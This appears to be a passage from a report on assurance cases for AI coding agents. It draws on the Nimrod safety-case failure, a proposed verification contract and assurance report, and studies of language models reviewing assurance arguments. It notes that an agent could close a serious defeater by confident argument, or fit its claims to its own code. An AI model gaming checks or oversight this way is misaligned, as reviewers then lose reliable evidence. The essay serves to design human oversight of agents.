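The duct was on the list of hazards as H73. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems did not properly assess H73 and left it "Open", along with 40% of all the hazards. At handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk from the duct as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of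 BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations and named the people he held responsible. He also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. Years of reorganisation and cuts at the ministry, including a target to reduce costs by 20% in five years, contributed to this. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

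QinetiQ's separation from the manufacturer gave no protection because QinetiQ did not read the evidence. A rule against signing the case while hazards remained open would have exposed the unfinished work, but the ministry's team could still have closed H73 by calling the risk tolerable. An agent can likewise close a defeater by arguing confidently that it does not matter. The merge gate should therefore require new evidence, or a decision by a named person outside the release team, before anyone closes a serious defeater.

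Haddon-Cave recommended short "risk cases", so named because they are meant to manage risks, not assume safety. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write these themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that the safety case existed. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

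Writing the case in-house is compatible with independence, which was also one of his main principles, because the author needs to know the system, while the assessor needs the freedom to reject the author's reasoning. In the payment example, staff who handle customer complaints could tell the author that people often log in again before retrying. The assessor should be someone who did not write the case and does not need the release.

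### A contract before the code and a report after it

Sion and April propose two documents that would bring some of this practice to coding agents. The first, a *Verification Contract*, states what someone must demonstrate before the company accepts the software. It lists specific guarantees for each requirement, the evidence each guarantee needs, and any questions the specification leaves open. An agent may draft the contract, but a person must approve it before the builder starts, so the builder cannot adjust the claims to fit its code.

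For the payment change, one guarantee could be that a user is never charged twice for the same order, however many times they try to pay, even if they log in again between attempts. The contract could then require tests that generate many sequences of payments, lost connections and logins. It could also require those tests to detect every fault the company plants in the retry key.

The second document is an *assurance report* on the finished software. It marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and describes the methods used and the strength of the results. It also lists the situations nobody checked. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because they know of no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. The report ends with a recommendation, and a person makes the decision.

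Their illustrative report recommends blocking a change because a retry after a timeout creates two transactions. Under "not verified", it lists simultaneous retries handled by different copies of the server, which the test environment cannot reproduce. This is the defeater in step 3 of the payment case. A reader of the report would know about the gap, whereas the people at the Nimrod handover meetings did not know how much work remained.

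Sion and April's experiment did not test whether a contract improves the evidence or whether a report improves release decisions, because their reviewer agents worked directly from the specification. Sion and April call for a study of how people use the reports.

The experiment suggests that agents may draft incomplete contracts. No agent asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which the illustrative contract lists as an open question. The person approving a contract therefore has to look for missing questions as well as check the ones listed.

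Sion and April also argue that a contract stays short enough to read because it grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code. That is plausible, but many faults involve two requirements together, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of requirements. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. The double charge, for example, comes from the combination of retrying and logging in again. The company will have to choose which combinations to guarantee.

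### Language models as authors and critics

By 2025, researchers had begun using language models to write assurance cases and to find defeaters. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works for NASA and concluded that the studies had not shown this to be effective. Some only asked models questions about GSN that online manuals answer. Others compared a model's output with published examples, which the model may have seen in training. In one, a model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had found in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases.

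*LLMs as Judges* tested four models from 2024 and 2025 as critics of assurance cases. Each model reviewed four published cases against each of the four GSN criteria, using three kinds of prompt with five runs each, for a total of 960 reviews. One review correctly pointed out that the case for a medical infusion pump gave no evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with. Others referred to parts of a case that did not exist, or left out duplicate labels that the model had been asked to list.

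The models also rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they rarely agreed on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. It counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, so it may exaggerate the differences. Even so, a merge gate should not depend on such a rating. One of the researchers judged the reviews highly informative when the prompt set out the steps to follow. But the study had no list of known flaws, so it could not measure how many the models missed.

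In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in an engineering project's report. The two lists shared many core risks, but each included some the other lacked. Neither included the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they identified the general type of problem.

He also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. If two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ defeaters and share *m* of them, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. For example, two lists of 40 that share 20 give an estimated total of 80. Bloomfield's estimate was about 70, which he called speculative. The method assumes that the lists are independent, and he notes that models with common training data are not. If both models tend to find the same obvious defeaters, *m* will be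 too large and the estimated total too low.

Translation can also weaken a claim. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro rewrite 285 real claims in a simple logical form so that software could reason about them. In 36 of them (13%), the model changed the meaning or lost part of it, often by dropping a qualifying phrase. In the payment case, dropping "including after a new login" would turn the right claim into the builder's mistaken one.

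*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) found that assurance cases written by models link claims in a different pattern from those written by people. This difference might help an assessor tell whether a model or a person wrote a case, but it does not show whether the case's argument is sound.

### Fluent arguments and explicit claims

One objection to using assurance cases with agents is that a model can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion in minutes. Writing a good case used to require understanding the system, so the finished document was some evidence that its author understood it. A model can do much of the writing, but Graydon and Lehman argue that the thinking is the hard part and that nobody can automate it. Bloomfield adds that a model's persuasive output can displace people's own thinking. The Nimrod case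 shows that a long document can give false comfort even when people write it.

The reply is that an explicit claim is easier to challenge than a general assurance that the code is safe. One sequence of events in which two attempts get different keys would refute step 2. Models can also help look for such flaws because, as slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2025) point out, they allow inexpensive analysis of informal arguments.

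This reply is convincing for claims that a test or an outside record could refute, such as those about retry keys. It is much weaker for a claim like "the team considered all relevant risks", because a model can keep generating arguments for it. Easily generated criticism also creates work for reviewers. If an agent lists 50 possible defeaters for a change and a person needs five minutes to consider each, reviewing the list takes more than four hours, even if only two of them matter.

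The company should therefore require every claim to come with a description of an observation that would disprove it, and ask agents to look for that observation instead of writing more arguments. If an agent produces a double charge on a test server, nobody needs to judge how persuasive its explanation was.

### When to reopen the case

Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases sat on shelves once they were finished. Agents make this problem worse because the code may change many times a day. Stripe was merging 1,300 agent-written changes a week, or about one every eight minutes, day and night, and no assessor can reread a safety case that often.

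The company can update the evidence far more often than it reviews the argument. Software can repeat the relevant tests after every change and attach the results to the exact version tested. A person needs to review the argument again when a claim or assumption may no longer be true, or when the evidence comes from a different source.

| Event | What software reruns | Does an assessor reopen the argument? |
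|---|---|---|
| The builder tidies the payment code | Tests for steps 2 and 3 | Only if a test fails or someone edits a test |
| The app starts retrying for three days | Tests for step 4 | Yes, because the 24-hour assumption is false |
| The company adds a second database | Tests for step 3, on the new arrangement | Yes, because the old test servers no longer match the live ones |
| A customer reports a double charge | All tests, plus the customer's sequence of events | Yes, even if every test passes |
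| The vendor updates the reviewer agent's model | The test with seeded faults | Yes, if a step relies on the agent's verdict |

The app change is easy to miss because it does not touch the payment code. Each assumption should therefore have an owner and, where possible, an automatic alarm. For step 4, the server could raise an alarm whenever a retry arrives more than 20 hours after the first attempt. Sion and April likewise propose adding new guarantees or open questions to the contract when incidents or production records contradict an assumption.

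Some changes will still invalidate an assumption without triggering anything. If this happens independently in one change in 1,000, the chance of at least one such change in a week of 1,300 is about 73% (1 − 0.999¹³⁰⁰). An assessor should therefore also reread the payments assurance case on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, and more often if they keep finding problems. This is practical for a four-step argument on one page, but not for a document as long as the Nimrod safety case.
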